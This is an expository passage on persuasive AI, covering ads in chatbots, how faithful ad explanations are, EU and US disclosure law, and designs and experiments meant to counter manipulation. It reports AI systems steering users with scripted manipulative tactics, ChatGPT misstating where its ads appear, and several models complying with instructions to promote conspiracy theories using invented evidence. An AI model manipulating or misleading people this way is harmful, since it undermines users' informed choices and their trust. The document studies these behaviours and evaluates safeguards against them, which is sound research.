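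OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, appear below its answers with a label, and do not influence those answers. The persuasive chatbot in the bookshop experiment, by contrast, promoted books in its own replies, and its "Sponsored" labels did little to change people's choices. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its labels cover more of the influence, because that influence is confined to a box under the answer. Users cannot check this separation for themselves. The separation also works in only one direction, because the conversation helps to determine the ad. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they need headphones before tomorrow's flight may be giving the ad system useful information.

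Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. According to the trade publication EcomCrew's *ChatGPT Ads Launch in 31 European Markets on August 24*, the ads shown there depend on the topic of the conversation, location, device type, time of day and language. The system could therefore show different ads to people who shop late at night, even without a personal profile of them.

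Asking ChatGPT about its ads may not help, because by default the model cannot see them, though users can share an individual ad with it. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter who had seen no ads asked why. ChatGPT replied, with a chart, that ads appeared only on mobile devices. OpenAI said this explanation was wrong.

In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, a paid product can appear within a list of recommendations under a "Sponsored" label. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) also describes tests in which these ads contain an "independent AI explainer", a product summary written by Google's model Gemini and shown beside the advertiser's own material. For some other shopping ads, Gemini will write a custom explanation of why the product may suit the person searching.

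The independent explainer, which Google presents as a source of transparency, may well contain useful facts about an espresso machine, but it does not explain why this machine's ad appeared instead of a competitor's. The explainer is also independent only of the advertiser, not of Google, which sells the ad. Google tells advertisers that the custom explanations will highlight reasons why "your product" may suit the customer. Such explanations are meant to persuade, and there is no sign that they would mention a reason to buy something else.

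Sharma (2026), in *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, announces a separate Google panel called "How this ad was made", which shows whether someone used AI to create or edit the ad. Users learn nothing about targeting or tactics from this information, and in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, a label of this kind did not make messages less persuasive.

Both companies are also trying out ads that hold conversations. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. The journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that these chats are clearly labelled as ads and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Users of a Sponsored Agent know whose goal it serves, unlike customers of the unlabelled shopping assistant. But the agent could still use many of the techniques that worked in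 the bookshop.

### Comparing explanations with the real targeting

Facebook has offered a "Why am I seeing this?" button for much longer, so researchers have had time to test it. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads aimed at volunteers and compared the criteria they had chosen with the explanations the volunteers received. The explanations were often incomplete or misleading, according to the summary in *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023). When the researchers had combined several criteria, Facebook tended to disclose the most common one, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding another that nearly everyone met.

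*Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) made a similar complaint. Facebook showed users only the two most innocuous targeting features, usually location and age, even if the advertiser had also used more personal ones. A user might read "You live in Leeds and are over 25" when their estimated income had mattered more.

Advertisers now often let Facebook's AI choose their audience, through a set of tools called Advantage+. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) found that the explanations for most local business and event ads did not mention location, and that most ads about a specific interest came with only generic targeting information. The study concludes that the move to AI targeting has made explanations less faithful and less useful for controlling which ads appear.

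The evidence is indirect, because Facebook does not reveal which ads use Advantage+. Some advertisers may have chosen broad audiences themselves. But the suggested cause is plausible, since an explanation that lists the advertiser's choices contains almost no information when the advertiser makes hardly any. Facebook would have to explain its model's choice instead, for example with a feature attribution.

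Explanations of ordinary posts and videos are even harder to check. *Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 notices, explanations and controls on six major social platforms, covering ads, recommendations and moderation. Many were easy to read, but few gave users a way to verify or challenge a decision, especially one about recommendations or rankings. The study did not test whether the explanations were accurate.

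Companies may also earn less if they explain more. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) found that ads became less effective when people learned that the targeting relied on practices they disliked, such as tracking them on other websites or inferring things they had never disclosed. Revealing practices that people accepted did not have this effect, and could even make an ad more effective on a platform they trusted. A strict duty to disclose would thus give companies a reason to drop the practices people dislike. But if companies can choose which factors to mention, they have a reason to mention the inoffensive ones, much as Facebook did.

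### What EU law makes explainable

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most specific rules about ads and recommendations. Under Article 26, an online platform must let each user see, for every ad it shows them, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that is somebody else. The platform must also provide "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see the ad, and about how to change them where possible.

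Article 27 covers recommender systems in general. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most to its recommendations and why. If users can choose between several versions of a recommender, switching must be easy. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) stresses that, under these articles, a user can expect an explanation of an individual ad but only a general description of how the system recommends everything else. It also presumes that secondary targeting factors are not "main parameters", so a platform may omit them.

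Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). This option does not itself explain anything, but a user who switches profiling off can see roughly what difference it made, and may learn more from that than from a paragraph in the terms and conditions.

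These categories fit AI assistants awkwardly. In August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to cover its advertising when it assesses the risks its service creates and, under Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, publish a searchable repository of its ads. It is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

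Articles 26 and 27, however, apply to online platforms, which the DSA treats as a different kind of service from search engines, so running a large search engine does not by itself oblige OpenAI to explain each ad. OpenAI might still have that duty, because *The EU Digital Services Act* argues that advertising networks are themselves online platforms, but a court might not extend this argument to ChatGPT's ad system.

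The DSA should at least make audits easier. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data about the risks that large services pose, and others may collect what is publicly visible. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. Similar requests could help researchers compare "About this ad" with the signals actually used to select an ad. Regulators have also begun to enforce the advertising rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of faults in its ad repository.

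**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for more individual explanations, but mainly for serious decisions. Under Article 15, people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her creditworthiness.

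The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

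The ruling requires explanations to be faithful as well as understandable, since they must describe what the company really did. But recommending headphones would rarely affect a customer as significantly as refusing them a contract. The shopping assistant's customer could still use another part of Article 15 to request a copy of the personal data the retailer holds about them, which would probably include the inference that they decide quickly at night.

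Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI-generated material. Users do not learn a chatbot's sponsor or goal from these disclosures.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list of high-risk systems includes AI meant to influence how people vote. But Article 86 might not entitle a voter who argued with a campaign's chatbot to an explanation, because trying to persuade someone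 is not obviously a decision about them.

Article 5 bans some kinds of influence instead of requiring companies to explain them. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, process harm is not enough without a serious outcome harm. Article 5 does not list disclosure as a defence, so a company could not make a prohibited technique lawful merely by adding a label.

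The ban has applied since February 2025. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 50 and 86. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most duties for high-risk systems and allowing more time for marking AI-generated content, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

**The United States.** American law has no general counterpart to these rules, but it requires some disclosures. The Federal Trade Commission treats ads disguised as independent content as deceptive. Lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant specific reasons, even when an algorithm made the assessment. California forbids companies to try to sell people something or influence their vote by misleading them about whether they are talking to a bot. Since 2025, New York has required many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used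 a customer's personal data to set a price. None of these requirements would make a shop explain why its assistant recommended one pair of headphones over another.

### What the shopping assistant may leave unsaid

If the retailer sells to customers in the EU, its duties depend partly on whether it also hosts offers from other sellers. If it does, it is a marketplace and counts as an online platform under the DSA, though small companies are exempt from Articles 26 and 27. General consumer law applies either way. It forbids hiding payments for a higher place in search results, and a chatbot's answer to a request for headphones would probably count as a search result.

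| Question | What the retailer must disclose | What it may leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Why this item? | Little about this particular pair | How far the seller's margin raised its score |
| How does the system work in general? | That the customer is talking to an AI, unless obvious; a marketplace must also publish its main ranking criteria | The exact weights of those criteria |
| Whose goal does it serve? | That someone paid for the promotion; a marketplace must also name the advertiser | How much they paid, and whether the headphones would have come first anyway |
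| Which persuasive tactic does it use? | Nothing specific, although a false low-stock message would be illegal | That a true low-stock message is there to create urgency |
| What has it inferred about the user? | The customer's personal data, on request; a marketplace must also give the main targeting parameters of a paid ad | How the inference changed the wording of the pitch |

The phrase "main parameters" gives the retailer considerable discretion over what to disclose. In the invented example with Shapley values, the assistant would have recommended the headphones at any hour, so a marketplace could argue that the late hour was a secondary factor and omit it. The margin contributed as much to the score as the match with the customer's request, so it should appear among the ranking criteria in the terms and conditions. But few customers read those while choosing headphones, and a general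 statement that margins matter would not reveal that the assistant recommended this pair because of its margin.

Article 5 of the AI Act probably wouldn't help the customer either, because buying decent headphones in a hurry is not a significant harm. A health coach that persuaded someone to replace their blood pressure medication with a sponsor's capsules would be much closer to what Article 5 bans. The law is therefore weakest where most commercial steering takes place, in small decisions that don't cause enough harm to trigger the ban or matter enough to require an individual explanation.

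### Do explanations do the work of reasons?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that lawmakers may do more harm than good if they respond by extending the right to an explanation. They identify four purposes for which the law so often requires judges, officials and others to give reasons.

- Reasons improve decisions, because people who have to justify themselves think more carefully and worry about how they will look.
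- They support due process by giving the people affected something to challenge.
- They respect human agency by treating those people as able to understand and criticise what happens to them.
- They strengthen the authority of whoever decides, since people accept decisions more readily when they know the grounds.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that explaining AI outputs to ordinary users fails to serve the first three purposes, or is unsuited to them. An algorithm does not become more careful because someone will later explain its output, and it has no reputation to protect. For due process, methods like SHAP produce clues meant for experts that a layperson may be unable to interpret. The company also has reason to keep its explanation vague, because someone refused a loan wants to use it to get the refusal reversed. For agency, the difficulty is that a machine's reasons are doubtful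 as a way of showing a person respect.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanations serve the fourth purpose too well. Language models can write convincing reasons for wrong answers, so a company may gain authority that its system does not justify. They also cite a 2017 survey by Nunes and Jannach, which found that research on explanations that increase trust or persuasiveness had grown sharply, while work on transparency had levelled off or declined.

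The law imposes its duties on companies, whereas this argument treats the machine as the decision-maker that reasons should restrain. A company's staff choose the training objective, accept the manufacturer's money and write the chatbot's instructions, and unlike the machine, they have reputations to protect. If a retailer had to tell each customer "We recommended this pair because we earn more from it", some managers would probably prefer to change the ranking. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence the people around a model, but expect the effect to be small. Kim, Barasz and John's findings suggest it could be larger where an honest explanation would put customers off.

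The objection about algorithms is also weaker for models that reason before they answer. When Zaman and Srivastava removed such a model's reasoning, its answer often changed, so written reasons can affect an output. This does not show that requiring a model to justify its decisions makes them fairer.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling addresses part of the due process criticism. The court rejected unreadable formulas as explanations, which were a concern for Wasserman Rozen and colleagues. It suggested describing how different data would have changed the result, which gives a layperson something to contest. A customer who learns that they were refused because of a supposedly unpaid bill can show that they paid it. A judge or regulator can also examine details that the customer never sees.

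Courts and lenders make the decision themselves, whereas a persuasive system such as a shopping assistant tries to influence a decision that the customer still has to make. Reasons can therefore improve the decision by informing the customer, even if they don't restrain the system. This argument is strong for facts such as battery life, which the customer can check and use.

It answers the worry about authority less well, since customers may follow a fluent explanation more readily without choosing better. A retailer has little to gain from disclosing reasons that make its recommendation less convincing, such as a payment, a high margin or an inference that the customer is in a hurry. A legal duty to explain recommendations would most need to specify these reasons.

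## How should a persuasive system explain itself, and how can that be tested?

A law could make the shopping assistant disclose the manufacturer's payment, the shop's margin and its guess that the customer is in a hurry, and the result could still be a page that nobody reads. Carli and colleagues propose five criteria for explanations that persuade without manipulating:

- The explanation should adapt to the conversation, not to a profile of the user.
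- Each recommendation should have its own explanation.
- Users should keep what they call "paternity of choice", meaning that they can recognise a decision as theirs.
- The information that matters most should come first.
- Regulators should judge the techniques a system uses, whether or not those techniques succeed.

### Applying the five criteria

Adapting to the conversation means basing the explanation on the user's doubts and counter-arguments. Language models make this easy. If a customer objects that the headphones look bulky, the assistant can discuss their size. Carli and colleagues hope such explanations will be more genuine, because the company cannot write them in advance to suit its interests. But good salespeople also answer objections, and a company can instruct a chatbot to answer them all in favour of the promoted pair.

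A conversation can also reveal as much about a customer as a profile. A customer who mentions a flight tomorrow has disclosed a deadline, which the assistant could use to find a pair in stock or to press for a quick sale. An auditor could check for that pressure by sending the same request with and without mentioning the flight and comparing the pitches.

Ignoring the profile can also harm users. If a user's profile shows that they are underweight, a health coach should begin with the danger of calorie tracking. Here the criterion about profiles conflicts with the one about order. A reasonable compromise would let the coach use facts that people have entered deliberately, but only to protect them.

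Explaining each recommendation separately keeps the evidence for good advice from seeming to support weak advice. Suppose the coach recommends a weekly plan of evening walks, a food diary and a sponsor's capsules, and explains that "this plan supports healthy blood pressure". The evidence for walking then seems to cover the capsules too. But people lose patience with explanations, as Carli and colleagues point out. The coach could keep each one to a line, with details on request, and give a full explanation again only when something changes, such as a company starting to pay for mentions.

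Carli and colleagues prefer paternity of choice to the law's traditional idea of autonomy, which assumes a consumer more rational than any real one. Under their criterion, people can own a decision made for emotional reasons, such as buying headphones for the colour, if those reasons make sense to them. This criterion is the hardest to check, because people can think of a good reason afterwards for a choice that a chatbot steered. In the bookshop experiment, most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after the debriefing.

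*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that order matters. In the study, 278 people saw four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. The researchers had edited some summaries to make them positive or negative. Summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when shown before the reviews and about 0.4 when shown after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

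Whoever sets the order of the information therefore has some power over the decision. Carli and colleagues suggest assessing which fundamental rights a system might affect and using that assessment to order the information. That seems excessive for a purchase like headphones. A simpler rule for shops would be to mention the payment before praising the product.

Judging techniques lets regulators act before anyone is harmed, and a company cannot excuse a manipulative tactic by saying it failed. Carli and colleagues count a practice as manipulative if it targets the vulnerabilities of a chosen person or group. A low-stock message shown to everyone might not count, but the same message shown only to hasty customers would. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know what the system had inferred about each customer. The criterion about profiles discourages companies from collecting such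 data, but a shop that does profile its customers should at least keep records for auditors.

### Explanatory metadata

Petrocchi and colleagues propose explanatory metadata, notes attached to a model's answer that give the reasons for its influence. Informative notes describe how the model interpreted the request. Justificatory notes give the rules behind the answer, causal notes describe what produced it, and precautionary notes warn about uncertainty or limits. The categories overlap. In the paper's example, a tutoring chatbot's reason for withholding a homework answer is both justificatory and precautionary.

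In the proposed workflow, a program collects signals such as the model's confidence, the rules in force, the alternatives and the user's profile. Separate modules turn these signals into notes, and the program logs the signals for later review. For the headphones, the notes might look like this:

| Kind of note | Text for the customer | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | "You asked for headphones under £80 and didn't mention a use, so I looked at general-purpose pairs." | The customer, by rereading the request and trying a more specific one |
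| Justificatory | "The shop instructs me to favour this brand because the manufacturer pays for promotion." | A regulator or auditor who can see the instructions and the contract |
| Causal | "I would not have recommended this pair if the shop earned less from it." | An engineer who can rerun the ranking model with a lower margin |
| Precautionary | "I don't know whether they will be comfortable. The stock message may make you hurry." | The customer, for comfort; researchers who show the page with and without the message, for its effect |

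The customer can easily check the informative note, but it reveals the least about steering. The notes about the payment and the margin would matter more to the decision, but only people with inside access could confirm them. Petrocchi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the system that influences the customer also writes the explanations. Their proposal lets the model paraphrase its constraints, so "favour this brand because its manufacturer pays" could become "I focus on brands that our shop trusts". It would be safer to take facts about payments and margins from the retailer's records and insert them into fixed sentences.

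Confidence scores need similar care. Petrocchi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reports 85% confidence in its information. A shop's model might be 85% confident that the customer will buy the headphones, which is little use to the customer. A useful score would predict whether the customer will be happy with them, and the shop could test it by checking whether about 85% of customers given a score of 85% were still happy a month later.

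The workflow also conflicts with the first of Carli and colleagues' criteria because it reads a user profile. To suit the explanation to the user's expertise, the assistant could instead ask the user how much detail they want.

The proposal relies on the indifference view of manipulation but may not satisfy it. Four accurate notes might help the customer, but like a "sponsored" label, they would not change why the retailer chose its pitch.

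Petrocchi and colleagues have not yet reported results. They plan to ask people how much they trust the explanations and to compare decisions made with and without them. The comparison is the better measure, because people can also trust a misleading explanation.

### Making people think first

An explanation cannot help someone who doesn't think about it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do for doctors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs for AI advice with 199 people.

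Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace a quarter of the time. One design made people answer before they saw the advice, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table covers the cases where the AI was wrong.

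| | Followed the AI's mistake | Identified the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Think-first designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The think-first designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI's advice was wrong. They made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which also counts the questions the AI got right. People found these designs more complex, and tended to like a design less the better it protected them from wrong advice.

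People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both parts of the task right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

More recent studies have tested these designs with generative AI. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. People were right 33.0% of the time without help, 48.8% when ChatGPT was available immediately, and 66.7% when they were invited to answer before it became available. Those invited to answer first also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as those with immediate access, perhaps because a first attempt had shown them that the puzzle was hard.

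ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so consulting it more was bound to help. The study therefore cannot show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. If a shop's assistant were biased, a design that made customers consult it more often could harm them.

The kind of thinking people are prompted to do also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained a deliberate error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions led to the lowest overreliance, but the difference was significant only compared with the what-if questions. Participants nevertheless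 found the what-if questions more helpful, and doing both was no better than examining the assumptions alone.

Extra effort did not clearly help against manipulation either. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulative tactics. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation. When it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and showed a question to think about.

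| Version | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no warning. At one point the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the people without a warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. The written reply may have distracted people, but with 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be due to chance.

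People resisted the steering without reporting that they had noticed it. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted messages. Measuring only detection would have made the warnings look ineffective.

This program worked from the text of the conversation, whereas DISARM took its labels from the agent's own plan. The program raised about four alerts per person at points where the script contained no manipulation. Its task was also easier than it would be in a real shop, because its definitions of the tactics closely matched the instructions used to produce them.

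In a think-first design, the shopping assistant could simply ask customers to list what matters most to them before it recommends anything. They could then compare the headphones with their list. The assistant could also show customer reviews before its own summary, since Wang and colleagues found that summaries have less influence when they come after the reviews. A daily delay would be harder to justify in a health coach, whose user has already decided to go for walks and only wants a reminder.

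### Refusing, correcting and switching off

A customer who learns that the assistant hurries people late at night needs a way to stop it. Carli and colleagues describe explanations as a control mechanism that lets users check that a system is working properly, and they want users to be able to disagree with its advice. In the headphones example, that would require at least a visible way to decline, a way to correct the assistant's guess about late-night shopping, and a switch that removes paid promotion from the ranking.

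Rahman and Adaji, in *Assessing Trustworthiness in Persuasive Prototypes*, showed pairs of app designs to 449 people. The more open designs included a "Learn More" button beside a book recommendation, separate switches for different permissions, a clearly visible "Skip" button on a subscription offer, and the option to delete personal data. About two-thirds of participants preferred the version with the explanation. But average trust ratings for the open designs were only 0.1 or 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the study reports no significance tests.

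Small differences in trust are a weak argument against such controls, because a control may be valuable even if it doesn't make people trust the company more. Measuring whether people can find the switch and whether it works would be more useful. An auditor could turn off paid promotion, repeat the request for headphones and see whether the promoted pair still ranks as high.

Controls can also shift work onto the customer. Someone who has to switch off urgency messages, paid rankings and late-night profiling separately in every shop will probably give up. The default settings therefore matter more than the number of controls.

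### Changing the system instead

If a company can remove a harmful influence, users do not need to read about it or resist it. Carli and colleagues argue for making a system as safe and dependable as possible before adding sophisticated explanations. An experiment with conspiracy theories shows how much one change to a chatbot's instructions can achieve.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against.

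The researchers then instructed the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it no longer promoted the theory and often argued against it. The groups being compared were recruited separately, but the difference is large.

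The instruction weakened the promotion of mostly false theories but left the case against them almost intact. Warnings that make people distrust everything an AI tells them would weaken both.

Some harmful influence remained because the model could still mislead with true statements, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context. An accuracy instruction would likewise stop the shopping assistant from inventing a shortage, but the assistant could still praise the promoted pair's battery without mentioning that a competitor's is better.

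The developer also has to want the change. In the last of the four experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points even when it was instructed to raise belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

A retailer could go further by removing its margin from the ranking. In the invented Shapley example, the assistant would no longer recommend the promoted headphones, and there would be no payment effect to explain. Customers would still benefit from being told reasons such as price and battery life. Someone independent would have to confirm that the margin was gone. But the retailer would lose the income from promotion, so it has a strong reason to prefer a label.

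### A test with honest and manipulative agents

Researchers could compare all these safeguards in an experiment that gives some people an honest agent and others a manipulative one. The honest agent would recommend the product that best met each person's stated needs. The manipulative agent would promote a sponsor's product through pressure and selective information. Sometimes the sponsor's product should also be the best one, so that people who automatically reject anything sponsored end up with a worse product.

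The experiment would randomly assign each person to an agent and either to a safeguard, such as an explanation or a think-first design, or to no safeguard. A separate group would use the manipulative agent with an accuracy instruction. All groups should take part during the same weeks and expect to receive what they choose.

Agreement with the agent is a poor measure of decision quality because it can rise while decisions get worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records four outcomes separately: following right advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding right advice. For headphones, advice should count as right if it recommends any pair the customer would find nearly as good as the best available.

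To test **endorsement after full disclosure**, researchers would tell customers about the payment, the tactics, the system's inferences and the alternatives after they choose, and offer a free exchange. Customers may still keep the product out of habit, so a comparison group should receive all this information before choosing. Suppose 60% of the steered customers choose the promoted product and 55% still want it after the disclosure, but only 30% of the comparison group choose it. The 25-point gap between 55% and 30% would suggest that many customers kept a product they would not have picked with full information.

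In a follow-up a month later, participants would rate the product again and say whether they would still choose it. They could also talk to a new agent without a safeguard, to show whether they had learned to recognise steering or had only responded to a warning. Researchers should try hard to reach people who returned the product or dropped out.

Full disclosure straight after the choice would affect the ratings a month later, so with harmless products, researchers could randomly vary when people learn the truth. They would need to correct false health claims immediately. Costello and colleagues corrected their models' false claims after the conversations, and belief in the conspiracy theories then fell below its starting level.

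Such an experiment would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in acceptance of bad advice, researchers would need about 385 people in each of two groups. To show that a safeguard reduces acceptance of the manipulative agent's advice by 10 percentage points more than it reduces acceptance of the honest agent's, they would need about 770 people in each of four groups.

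### Better detection or more suspicion?

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate an improved ability to recognise manipulation from a greater readiness to suspect it. Suppose that after talking to an agent, people say whether they think it was manipulating them. A hit is a suspicion about a manipulative agent, and a false alarm is a suspicion about an honest one. The ability to tell them apart is

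$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If people suspect both agents equally often, d′ is 0.

In this invented example, a warning raises the hit rate from 60% to 80%, but it doesn't look like a success once false alarms are counted.

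| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 80% |
| False alarms | 40% | 60% |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| **d′** | **0.51** | **0.59** |

The ability to tell the agents apart has barely improved. Readiness to suspect an agent, measured as the average of z(H) and z(F), has changed much more, rising from 0 to 0.55. If the warning had raised hits to 80% and left false alarms at 40%, d′ would have more than doubled, to 1.09.

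The warning's practical effect depends on how common manipulation is. If half of all agents are manipulative, people judge 60% of agents correctly with or without the warning. If 10 of 100 agents are manipulative, people without the warning catch 6 and wrongly suspect 36 honest ones. With the warning, they catch 8 and wrongly suspect 54, so correct judgements fall from 60 to 44.

Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. Wrongly doubting an honest headphone recommendation wastes a few minutes on comparison, but trusting a coach that recommends replacing blood pressure medication with capsules could be dangerous. Researchers should therefore report hits and false alarms as well as d′, so that others can weigh the two kinds of error.

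The same calculation works for actions if rejecting bad advice counts as a hit and rejecting good advice counts as a false alarm. Measuring actions matters because Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people could resist steering without flagging it. Their main result covers only choices that the chatbot steered, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings also made people reject good suggestions. Their test conversations also include choices at neutral points, which future experiments could use to test this.
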